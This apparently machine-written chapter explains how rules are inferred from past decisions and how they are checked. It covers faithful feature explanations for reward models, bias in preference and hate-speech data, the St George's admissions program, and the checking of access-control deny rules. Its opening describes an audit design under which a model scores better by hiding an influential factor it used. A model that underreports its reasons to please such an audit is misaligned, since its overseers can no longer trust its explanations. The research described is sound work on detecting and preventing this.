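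Checking only the reasons that someone reports can discourage honesty. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that reports how much each factor influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor replaces a factor several times, notes how often the answer changes, and deducts the squared difference between this share and the report. Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time, and the auditor tries three replacements. The measured share varies by chance, so an honest report of 0.5 loses 0.5 × 0.5/3, or about 0.083 points, on average. If the auditor checks only the factors that the model reports as important, a report of zero loses nothing, so the model scores better by hiding the factor. Zhang and colleagues propose reserving some checks for factors chosen without regard to the report. A clinic creates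 the same incentive if it questions its supervisor only about the reasons the supervisor has volunteered.

### Changing the feature that the rule names

A more direct test is to change the feature named in the rule and keep everything else the same. In the length example, this could mean padding the shorter, more accurate answers with harmless words or trimming the longer ones. If the annotators' choices stay the same, length wasn't the reason for them.

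*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) applied this test to reward models. One language model reads two responses and describes behaviors that might explain the difference in their scores, such as answering the question before giving background. Another then adds or strengthens the behavior in the lower-scored response and removes or weakens it in the higher-scored one. The explanation passes if these edits raise the lower score and reduce the higher one.

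The researchers used the same test to create training data. They had an explainer produce several explanations for each pair, then trained it to favor those that passed both edits over those that didn't. They evaluated three trained explainers on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. They compared these explainers with GPT-4o without this training and with an older method that picks attributes such as clarity from a fixed list.

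| Source of the explanations | Passed both edits | Predicted which response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| Trained explainers | 38–48% | 82–92% |

The trained explainers did better than GPT-4o for every reward model, by 3 to 13 percentage points. The great majority of their explanations correctly predicted which response had won, but more than half failed at least one edit. Many explanations therefore seem to identify a real difference between the responses but get its effect on the reward model wrong, as "longer" did for the annotators. Clumsy editing may explain some failures, but two language-model judges rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average in a check on 50 pairs.

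Passing both tests is only moderate evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a quarter of explanations would pass if irrelevant edits moved scores up or down at random. An edit can also change more than the behavior it targets. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving any context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. But that response had wrongly suggested that cattle have wings, so the score may have risen because the new sentence was correct. The other edit is more convincing because it kept the correct answer and moved it to the end of the response's explanation, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75.

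An explanation can pass and still describe a policy that nobody intended. One prompt asked for the solution of 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. Both responses were wrong. The higher-scored one worked through the problem in steps and arrived at 24, while the other just gave 4. The explanation that the reward model favored step-by-step solutions passed both edits, so it was faithful to the reward model.

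Changing one feature at a time can also miss a reason. Suppose the supervisor refuses all clerks and also refuses everyone who isn't assigned to the patient. An unassigned clerk would still be refused if only their role or only their assignment changed, so neither seems to matter until both are changed. The method also requires a decider who is available to judge the altered case, because past decisions cover only the cases that happened.

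In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could replace experiments that edit its prompt. Their system finds odd behavior in a language model, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behavior recurs in 30 new responses. In one case, misleading parameter names seemed to cause a coding error by Gemma, so renaming them should prevent it. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a behavior. Its predictions were no better with the tools than with the transcript alone. They conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive, and that ideally someone should run the experiment.

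### Several rules that fit equally well

Sometimes many different rules predict the decisions about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 language models that learned to turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. Given "The nurse will return", a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and both rules produce "Will the nurse return?" But given "The nurse who has left will return", the first rule produces "Has the nurse who left will return?" and the second produces "Will the nurse who has left return?"

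All 79 models were perfect on the kind of sentence they had trained on, where the two rules agree. On sentences where the two rules differ, the models fell into two groups, one for each rule. Someone who tested only the familiar kind of sentence could have attributed either rule to any of the models without finding a mistake. Similarly, testing an inferred constitution only on cases like the examples it came from may not reveal that it is the wrong one.

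It therefore helps to infer several good rule sets and look for cases where they disagree. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share an assumption built into the hypothesis language. The clinic's five rules, for example, all admit assigned clerks.

### Using a rule and stating it

A language model that classifies cases correctly may be unable to state the rule it uses. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) found that GPT-3 completely failed to state seven of ten simple rules, even after further training on correct explanations. GPT-4 did much better. Later experiments have used more demanding tests.

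In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave GPT-4 descriptions of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", each labeled true or false according to a hidden rule. GPT-4 had to state the rule and then label new objects. For 34 rules built from "and", "or", "not" and "one or the other but not both", its labels matched its own stated rule 96.3% of the time, but only 44.1% of the rules it stated at the end were equivalent to the hidden ones. For example, when the hidden rule was "blue or small", it answered "small triangle or rectangle", which fits 70% of the known labels.

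GPT-4 was therefore good at describing its own labels and much worse at finding the rule behind the examples. However, it wrote the rule before labeling, so it may have followed its own text. Asking for the rule may also have changed how it decided, since its accuracy on the last quarter of the objects was 93.4% when it had to state a rule and 98.7% when it didn't.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary people, each with random weights for five attributes, such as an apartment's ceiling height. The training text never stated the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, and compared the answers with the weights inferred from their choices. The correlations were 0.54 and 0.50, up from 0.10 and −0.01 before training, so common sense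 can't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half of the people raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

These reports are informative but imprecise, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. They also don't prove that the models examined their own workings. Singh and colleagues note that the reports may reflect self-knowledge stored during training. Where the reports come from matters less to someone who just needs an accurate rule.

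This ability seems to depend on model size. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which also uses randomly generated preferences, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.92 on its decisions and 0.83 on the faithfulness of its reports, without training in reporting. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also decided well, but their faithfulness scores were negative.

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, by Ryd, reports that two fairly small models could not correctly explain more complex rules they had learned. Both learned an invented board game in which a piece can capture only from certain squares, but they gave false rules when asked to explain it. As a control, Ryd also tested whether a model could guess a rule before training. On a task that required adding two numbers, the model often stated the rule correctly after training, but it had guessed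 the rule about as often before. The training was very narrow, which may have made the rules harder to put into words.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 more recent models on realistic cases, such as whether an employee will soon quit. Five other models tried to predict each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. Seeing the model's explanation of its original answer improved their predictions by 11% to 37%, more than seeing explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

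Some standards may be impossible for one language model to put into words for another, at least with current models. Spangher and colleagues ran their labeling procedure on 1,270 criteria for judging texts. Models could already convey 321 of them, and results for another 884 were still improving with more capable models. Results for the other 65 leveled off below those for the planted rules. These criteria often depend on identity and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes. Showing the second model 90 labeled texts instead of 30 didn't help, and neither did using the much stronger GPT-5.6.

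People can apply many of these criteria consistently. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 criteria, and in 76% of those, people agreed moderately or strongly. If an inferred rule for such a standard keeps failing on new cases, better wording may not fix it, and people who know the community may have to keep making the decisions.

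## Accidental patterns that become rules

An unintended regularity is a pattern in the examples that a method turns into a rule although nobody meant it as one. Such a rule can still describe past decisions accurately. Suppose the only supervisor at the clinic on Friday afternoons is always in a hurry and refuses every request without listening. A learner would infer that the clinic closes its records on Friday afternoons, and this rule would predict new decisions perfectly. The remedy depends on the cause of the pattern. In this case, more Friday decisions by the same supervisor would only make the false rule look better supported.

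### Features that accompany quality

When people choose better answers, they also select for features that tend to accompany them, such as length or neat formatting. Findeis and colleagues looked for such patterns in three preference datasets. They used ICAI to generate 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, selected by hand the ones that looked like biases, and had GPT-4o-mini apply them to about 13,000 preferences. The table shows how often four of these principles matched the human label when they applied, with their coverage in parentheses.

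| Select the response that… | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| is "overly lengthy" | 57.7% (96.9%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| uses a numbered list | 71.6% (17.7%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
| takes a firm position without nuance | 49.1% (31.2%) | 57.1% (11.4%) | 58.6% (10.8%) |
| puts neutrality before information | 58.0% (46.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |

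The first principle matches only 57–58% of labels on two datasets, but it applies to nearly every pair. ICAI ranks principles by correct choices minus wrong ones, so this one would score about 1,120 on PRISM. The principle about numbered lists would score about 570, although it is right far more often when it applies.

Annotators probably did not want answers that were too long, although the inferred principle favors "overly lengthy" ones. GPT-4o-mini judged this principle relevant to about 97% of pairs on both datasets. It is unlikely that so many pairs contained an overlong answer, so the model probably interpreted "overly lengthy" as "longer". A mild tendency to pick the longer answer, which may also have been more complete, thus became a principle that favors excessive length. The preference for definitive answers may have a similar explanation. Findeis and colleagues suggest that annotators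 may have been reacting against models that hedge too much.

Formatting seems to matter even when length is held constant. Under that condition, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of winning on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) by 19 percentage points. Users may really prefer text that is easy to scan, but a model trained on their choices could also learn to format a poor answer well.

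Small samples make such accidents more likely. When Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from 65 AlpacaEval pairs at a time, three of six runs produced a principle favoring verbose or redundant answers. Across the whole dataset, a principle favoring overly long answers was right on 52.2% of about 520 relevant pairs, and guessing could easily do as well. The comparison is rough because the wording differed between the two experiments, but it suggests that some runs produced a principle that the full dataset hardly supports.

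### Options that never varied

If a feature never varies, as when both responses in every pair are polite, the labels can't be used to infer a rule about it. If it varies only very rarely, the labels can be misleading. In the test by Findeis and colleagues, a principle favoring ambiguous or non-committal language applied to only one of the 648 AlpacaEval pairs (0.2%) and matched its label, which gave it an accuracy of 100%. On PRISM, it applied to about 970 pairs and matched 47% of the labels. ICAI's coverage threshold would remove such a principle, but a method that ranked principles by accuracy alone would put it first.

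An option can also vary across the examples but never in the cases where it matters. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasize environmental sustainability win 34 percentage points less often than otherwise expected. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. If so, the labels show that people dislike irrelevant remarks about the environment, but little about what they want when they ask how to travel with low emissions. A reward model trained on these pairs might still penalize responses for emphasizing sustainability, even when it is relevant.

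### Prejudice and disagreement among deciders

Sometimes the pattern comes from the deciders' own prejudice. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Dr Franglen, a staff member, wrote it to save work and, the school hoped, to make selection more consistent. Franglen analyzed how colleagues chose whom to interview and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 it did all the initial screening.

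The application form didn't ask about race, so the program deduced it from surname and place of birth. It gave women and members of racial minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what the staff already did. The program was a success if judged by how well it reproduced past decisions. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, includes the case.

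In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two large collections of tweets that crowd workers had labeled for toxic language. They estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

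Classifiers trained on the labels learned the same pattern. The first wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. The second classifier's error rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

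These figures alone don't prove that the annotators were at fault, because the tweets in the two dialects might have differed in content. Sap and colleagues therefore had new workers judge the same 1,351 tweets under different conditions, collecting five judgments per tweet in each condition. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| Information given to workers | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
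|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet's likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Every reduction is statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Since the tweets stayed the same, the lower figures must come from how people judged them. But some workers may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about 75% of the workers were white, so the experiment doesn't establish the right figure.

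Ratings also vary with annotators' beliefs. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. But *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), the study behind that finding, detected no effect of annotators' own race on their ratings of posts in the dialect, so hiring a more diverse group of annotators may not be enough to remove the pattern.

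Even unprejudiced deciders can produce an accidental rule when they disagree. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses written in paragraphs instead of bullet points win 48 percentage points less often, so the pooled labels strongly support a rule in favor of lists. Yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs. Enforcing the rule as a shared standard will impose the majority's taste on the rest.

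### Records that leave cases out

The way someone collects examples can create a pattern before anyone judges them. The first of the two tweet collections began with 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. Workers then labeled 77% of its 24,783 tweets offensive and 6% hate speech, leaving 17% that were neither. In the second collection, which used a different sampling method, 54% of tweets had no problem.

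A learner trained on the first collection gets few harmless tweets, so it may treat a word as offensive only because the search returned mostly offensive uses of it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites earlier evidence that words for social identities can become false signs of toxicity when they are over-represented in abusive training examples. Selective recording can't fully explain the dialect bias, however, because workers judged identical tweets differently when they knew the likely dialect.

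Researchers also leave out cases to make the data cleaner. For Reddit, Movva and colleagues followed the dataset creators' advice and kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. This filter makes the labels more reliable but removes close contests. A rule inferred from the remaining clear wins may not hold for the borderline cases where someone would most need it.

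### Preferences supplied by the rule writer

When a language model proposes the candidate rules, its biases about what counts as a good reason can affect which rules it suggests. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble suggesting both flattering and unflattering principles from a single prompt. ICAI reduces this problem by using a second prompt.

That doesn't fully solve the problem. Movva and colleagues ran ICAI on five datasets and compared its top ten principles for each with the top ten features from their own method, which identifies differences between responses before using any labels. On LMArena, ICAI missed two of the strongest patterns, users' preferences for unsafe answers and for elaborate formatting. Its principles included reasons that sound more respectable, such as addressing the request "with creativity and clarity". Across the five datasets, 28 of ICAI's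 50 principles were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 43 of their method's 50 features.

Refusals distinguish the two responses in 16% of LMArena's pairs and formatting in 45%, so ICAI's filter against rare principles probably didn't remove the principles about them. A model trained to turn down harmful requests may be less likely to suggest that someone wanted a harmful request fulfilled. But nobody has tested this explanation directly, and ICAI could also have lost these principles when it randomly kept one suggestion from each cluster. The comparison also comes from the competing method's developers.

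### Opposite preferences about refusals

In the missing LMArena pattern, a response that refuses the user's request wins 31 percentage points less often than otherwise expected. Movva and colleagues confirmed that where this refusal feature is strongest, the refused requests were toxic and the other response often complied. The opposite holds in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of preferences for helpful and harmless answers, where responses that go along with violent or illegal requests win 14 points less often than those that refuse.

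How people produced the two datasets probably explains much of this. On LMArena, people vote on answers to their own requests. For the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers, and annotators then chose the less harmful of two. Both groups' choices suited their situations, so the preference against refusals is unintended only for a developer who takes LMArena votes as a general standard for good answers. Developers often mix several datasets for training, and a mixture of these two would give a model contradictory training on refusals.

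Movva and colleagues tested a simple repair. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the feature was strongest, so that the refusal was marked as the better answer, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the corrected data. The corrections raised the model's accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so training on the original labels had made the model prefer unsafe answers. Its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change measurably.

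The repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, but the improvement is large for such a small change to the data. Reversing the labels also changed LMArena's ranking of language models. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points on its rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers reversed those labels because they judged that a model should not learn the voters' preference, a judgment that did not come from the data.

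### An accident or a local norm

An odd pattern is harder to handle when nobody can say whether it was intended. Suppose the clinic has refused all 50 requests for records made on Friday afternoons. The cause could be one hurried supervisor, or a real norm that keeps the records closed for a weekly audit. The probability of 50 refusals is 1 under either explanation, so by Bayes' rule the refusals leave the odds between them unchanged, as would another 5,000. A high count can rule out coincidence, but it can't distinguish a norm from any other cause that operates every time.

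The strangeness of a pattern is also poor evidence that it is accidental, because communities do enforce arbitrary rules, which the silly rules in NormGym imitate. A case where an accident and a norm would lead to different reactions is more useful. When another supervisor covers a Friday and grants the requests, the pattern was probably an accident if nobody complains and probably a norm if colleagues object.

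The dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment is a real case of this kind. Movva and colleagues think annotators disliked these remarks only because they were irrelevant, partly because 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically center or left-leaning and so seem unlikely to oppose environmental concern. But they also found that the strength of the dislike varies significantly with annotators' politics and country, and the estimated spread implies that about one annotator in ten favors such responses. If irrelevance were the only cause, politics should make little difference. Irrelevance and political views may both contribute, and pairs in which the user asks about the environment would help to separate them.

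In the dialect case, two communities have different norms. Sap and colleagues note that a publicly available detector gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the phrase as harmless. Some words are also acceptable when members of a community use them but offensive when outsiders do. A rule based only on a post's words can't express that norm, however many posts someone collects. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledge that checking this would require a deep understanding of the norms involved.

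An accident can also turn into a norm. If the clinic's staff stop asking for records on Fridays and begin to scold newcomers who ask, they are upholding a norm, even though it began with one supervisor's bad mood. An observer would then be right to report it, though its origin would still be a good reason for the clinic to abolish it.

### Exposing a bias or legitimizing it

Findeis and colleagues argue that bias is easier to deal with in written principles than in a reward model, because people can read and edit the principles. The LMArena repair supports this, because a readable description led the researchers to the labels that caused the problem.

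People had long suspected discrimination in medicine, and the admissions program at St George's helped to prove it. Yet the school admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most other London medical schools did. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. This made Lowry and Macpherson worry about what was happening at the schools that nobody had investigated.

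But the same case shows how a written rule can allow a bias to persist. The program had done all the initial screening for about four years when two senior lecturers reported it to the Commission in December 1986. Many of the staff didn't know what it contained, and those who knew failed to report the bias. A procedure designed to be consistent can look fairer than a panel's judgment while applying the panel's prejudice to every applicant.

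Once a pattern is a rule, people may also find respectable reasons for it. Lowry and Macpherson mention the concern that some overseas doctors don't speak English well enough to practice, but point out that this could not excuse St George's, because everyone who applied through the ordinary university form would have had a good command of English. Findeis and colleagues warn of a similar problem with constitutions for demographic groups. Several explanations may fit a group's choices equally well, and a malicious person could pick the one that supports a prejudice.

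Reading a rule reveals a bias only if the rule names it. A ban on posts that contain a certain swear word doesn't mention any dialect, yet it may remove far more posts by speakers of one dialect than by others. Noticing this requires comparing outcomes between groups. At St George's that was impossible for race, because the form didn't record it and nobody knew what proportion of applicants came from minorities. The absence of a suspicious principle isn't reassuring either. Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of gender or minority bias in their constitutions, but they attribute this to limited data and to a method that favors broadly applicable principles.

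On balance, it is better to write the rule down, because the Commission would have found it harder to prove how panel members were judging applicants in their heads. But St George's had a readable rule for years, and that didn't protect applicants until someone who understood the rule was willing to complain.

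## Checking and approving a rule before it is enforced

After ten decisions, the clinic's best rule allows a request if the person is assigned to the patient, or is a doctor in an emergency. It reproduces everything the supervisor has decided, including the answers to two separating cases, but the clinic can't enforce it yet. The examples left several questions open:

| What the rule needs | What the clinic still has to settle |
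|---|---|
| Conditions that someone can observe | How the software knows there is an emergency |
| Scope | Whether "opening a record" includes editing or printing it |
| Exceptions | Whether patients may seal their records |
| Default | Whether to refuse requests that no rule covers |
| Priority over other rules | Whether a seal or an emergency comes first |
| Consequence | What happens if a doctor declares a false emergency |
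| Authority | Who may adopt the rule for the whole clinic |

Observation is a common problem, and *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) points out that monitors can't always see every action a norm regulates. Designers can add monitors, adapt the norm to what the monitors can see, or reconstruct missing actions from the ones they observed. No sensor detects an emergency at the clinic, so the clinic could change the condition to "a doctor has declared an emergency", which software can check. The doctor who wants the record would then decide whether there is an emergency, instead of the supervisor.

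Software can refuse most forbidden requests, but it can't refuse a false emergency declaration that it can't recognise, so the consequence of a violation is important. A full specification of a norm has to settle whether a violation is repaired or punished, according to *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022). The clinic might repair the harm by telling the patient, or punish the doctor by withdrawing the right to declare emergencies.

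### Reviewing the clinic's rule

The review begins by running the rule on past decisions. The program or person that will enforce the rule should run it, because another might apply it differently. The clinic's rule passes this test, but it would probably fail to match some decisions in a longer record, and a reviewer should read each mismatch.

Next, the reviewer lists the requests that the rule covers but no precedent does. The clinic's columns distinguish 24 types of request, and the supervisor has decided ten. Of the other 14, the rule refuses five and allows nine, which are over-assignments. All nine give permission to assigned staff, and four of them give it to clerks. If a policy covers too many types of request to list, a solver can search for requests that the new policy allows and the old one refuses, and then for requests that the old policy allows and the new one refuses. *Synthesizing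 Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) explains that if both searches succeed, neither policy is simply stricter than the other.

The clinic then asks the supervisor about the doubtful entries. Suppose the supervisor replies that an assigned clerk needs appointment times but should never see clinical notes. None of the five rules in the clinic's version space fits this answer, because all of them admit assigned clerks. The clinic limits the assignment condition to nurses and doctors, which reduces the number of allowed request types from 14 to 10.

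The fourth step is to compare the rule with the clinic's other rules. If patients may seal their records, for example, no past case shows whether an emergency should override the seal. In systems where denials take precedence, the seal blocks access even in an emergency unless someone adds an exception to the sealing rule. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) describes a tool for writing access policies that uses a language model to look for such contradictions, requests that no policy covers, and indirect routes around a ban. A clerk who can't open a record but can print the ward's summary sheets would have such a route.

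The clinic should also record where each part of the rule came from, so that anyone who questions the rule later can see which parts have the least evidence. Emergency access for doctors is based on one real decision and one answer about an imagined case. Excluding clerks is based on a single answer, and no assigned clerk has ever asked for a record. Refusing access by default was a design choice.

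Finally, the clinic sets a date to revise the rule, perhaps in six months, and lists events that would prompt an earlier revision, such as a new job role or a sudden rise in declared emergencies. Rules need revising because they accumulate. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), which draws on interviews with network staff at three universities, gives the example of a department that blocks outside access to its code server and later takes on an outside collaborator. Someone then has to add an exception to the first rule, and the change may have side effects elsewhere.

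### Prohibitions that contradict other rules

Suppose a clinic's staff handbook says "Only assigned staff may open patient records." A careful reader could turn this into a rule that denies access to everyone else, which would shut out an unassigned doctor in an emergency. In October 2026, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured how often this kind of mistake happens. They studied deny rules drawn from policy text, but rules inferred from examples can be checked for the same mistake in the same way.

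The researchers used five public access policies, each with formal rules and a prose description. One researcher and three language models read only the prose and wrote deny rules, which a trusted program would enforce regardless of what the other rules permitted. The researchers finalized the wording of the deny rules before testing them on every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy. A deny rule failed if it blocked even one request that the formal rules permitted.

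They also recorded how each deny rule came about. A deny rule can come from an explicit restriction, such as "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices", or from misreading a permission, such as "The author of an item can read it", as a ban on other readers. The first two columns of figures below cover only explicit restrictions, which occur in just two of the five policies, E-Document and Workforce. The last two show what would happen if an organization enforced each writer's complete set of deny rules without checking it.

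| Writer | Rules from explicit restrictions | Wrong | Permitted requests blocked, E-Document | Permitted requests blocked, Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 23 | 70% | 51.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 | 50% | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | 58% | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 66% | 70.2% | 78.0% |

Most of these errors occur because a sentence with "only" usually applies just to its own section of the policy, whereas a request is allowed if any rule in the policy permits it. For example, the rule about invoices conflicts with another that lets auditors read them. Of the 137,454 wrongly blocked requests that the researchers traced, 97% were permitted by a rule other than the one the deny rule was derived from. The E-Document and Workforce policies each cover several client organizations, but limiting each deny rule to the client named in its section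 heading repaired only 11 of 79 faulty rules, because most conflicts were between subsections.

Testing a random sample of requests isn't enough. If a deny rule wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a sample of 1,000 has about a 51% chance of missing all of them. Checking every request took the researchers' program about a tenth of a second for 55 rules on a 2014 laptop.

Faulty deny rules can also look like an improvement to a security manager who counts only improper access. When the researchers combined their unchecked deny rules with a learned classifier, the share of forbidden E-Document requests that got through fell from 30% to 8%, but the system also denied 54% of the requests the policy permits.

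These rates come from two policies and three models from one company, so they don't measure how often human policy writers would make the mistake. The cause is better established, because 15 sentences led every writer who used them to produce a faulty rule. The check also relies on the formal permissions being correct. If the clinic's handbook and its software conflict, the permission may be wrong, and the managers have to decide which one to change.

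### Rules that cover no case

A deny rule that applies to no request cannot block a permitted one, so it always passes the previous check. Of the 113 deny rules that the three language models wrote, 12 applied to no request. One sentence in the E-Document policy restricts "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in its data are unregistered, so the rule that each model wrote from this sentence had no effect.

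A rule can also fail to match any requests because it uses a different name from the data. If a clinic bans "contractors" from patient records but its staff database calls them "agency staff", the ban stops nobody, although managers will believe it is in force. The remedy is to count the requests that each rule covers and investigate every zero. A zero isn't always an error, because the case the rule covers may not have come up yet, but someone should confirm that it could.

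A policy's permissions can also be empty, so that it allows no requests. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found this in 41 of 587 test policies for Amazon's cloud. Researchers had generated most of the 587 by altering a few originals, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in policies in use.

### Revising a rule once its effects are known

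A rule can pass every check and still work badly. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes a hypothetical 10-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The road's managers want no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it, but a driver who obeys the limit needs at least 40. They could relax the rule by raising the limit to 20 km/h or by applying it only in heavy traffic. They can strengthen a rule that is too weak by making it forbid more. Any other change, such as giving priority to cars from the opposite direction on a narrow road, is an alteration.

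The managers could also cut the fine to €5, so that more drivers would break the limit and arrive on time. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) automates such changes by learning how obeying or breaking a norm affects the system's goals and then adjusting the sanction. For people, a token fine is a poor solution because it keeps in force a rule that the managers hope drivers will break.

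*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that revises a norm using records of what happened. One example norm forbids a car to exceed 70 km/h from when it enters the second kilometre of a highway until it reaches the seventh. A monitor records each journey, and a separate evaluator labels the result good or bad. The norm's accuracy is the share of journeys in which the driver either obeyed it and the result was good, or broke it and the result was bad. The program generates variants by changing when the norm starts, what it forbids or when it ends, then picks the most accurate norm from the original and a random sample of variants. It doesn't look for a perfect norm because even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, as *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) shows.

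The researchers tested this on 100 simulated highways, each with a randomly generated norm and 1,500 vehicles. A journey counted as good if the vehicle's emissions and travel time were both low. Average accuracy was 54% for the original norms, 56% after weakening, 75% after strengthening and 78% after alteration. Dell'Anna and colleagues explain that weakening hardly helped because the original norms were already too weak. Across all their experiments, accuracy rose by about 30% on the journeys used to revise the norms but only about 13% on new ones. A carefully chosen norm would also leave less room for improvement than a random one.

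At the clinic, the evaluator would be whoever judges that a patient waited too long or that a colleague read a neighbour's file out of curiosity. A quarter of the simulated drivers ignored the norm, which showed what happened when someone broke it. The clinic would have less of this evidence, because software that refuses every forbidden request leaves no violations to observe. Emergency declarations are an exception, so the clinic should record how each one turned out.

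### A regularity is not yet an obligation

Even if the rule passes every test, a nurse could object that it only describes what one supervisor used to do. In 1961, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished shared rules from shared habits by whether people treat a departure as a fault. The supervisor may have admitted every assigned nurse for a year without thinking it would be wrong to turn one away.

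Cheriyan and colleagues describe a different view, found in research on software agents, in which the most common practice becomes the norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan designed a more careful learner, which keeps its beliefs about whether others are complying with a norm separate from its beliefs about the rest of their behavior. Evidence from such a learner can support the claim that a community treats something as required, but it doesn't establish whether the clinic should require it or who has the right to do so.

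The nurse could also complain about a lack of notice. Suppose the clinic runs its new rule on last year's log and finds 30 record openings that the rule would have refused. Disciplining those staff would punish them for not guessing a rule that nobody had written down. The complaint is weaker from someone the supervisor had already rebuked for the same thing, but fully justified from a newcomer. Dell'Anna and colleagues' highway system provides notice by sending vehicles the norms and sanctions so that they can take both into account.

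Legitimacy is a third difficulty. The supervisor had the authority to decide individual requests, but perhaps not to make policy for the clinic, and the analyst who ran the learning program had no authority to do either.

The usual reply to the objections about authority and notice is that explicit adoption makes the rule binding. If the clinic's director has the power to make such rules, adopts this one and announces when it takes effect, that act binds staff, and the supervisor's old decisions serve only as reasons for the draft. This answers both objections as long as nobody applies the rule to earlier conduct. Adoption doesn't make a bad rule fair, though. St George's admissions program would still have discriminated even if it had been formally adopted. Adoption also means little if the director misunderstands what the rule permits.

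### How well people catch faulty rules

Such misunderstandings are common. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would guarantee that a team of robots won a simple game of capture the flag. Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. They were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose, and the second error matters most to an approver. They were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong. People who knew formal logic scored somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

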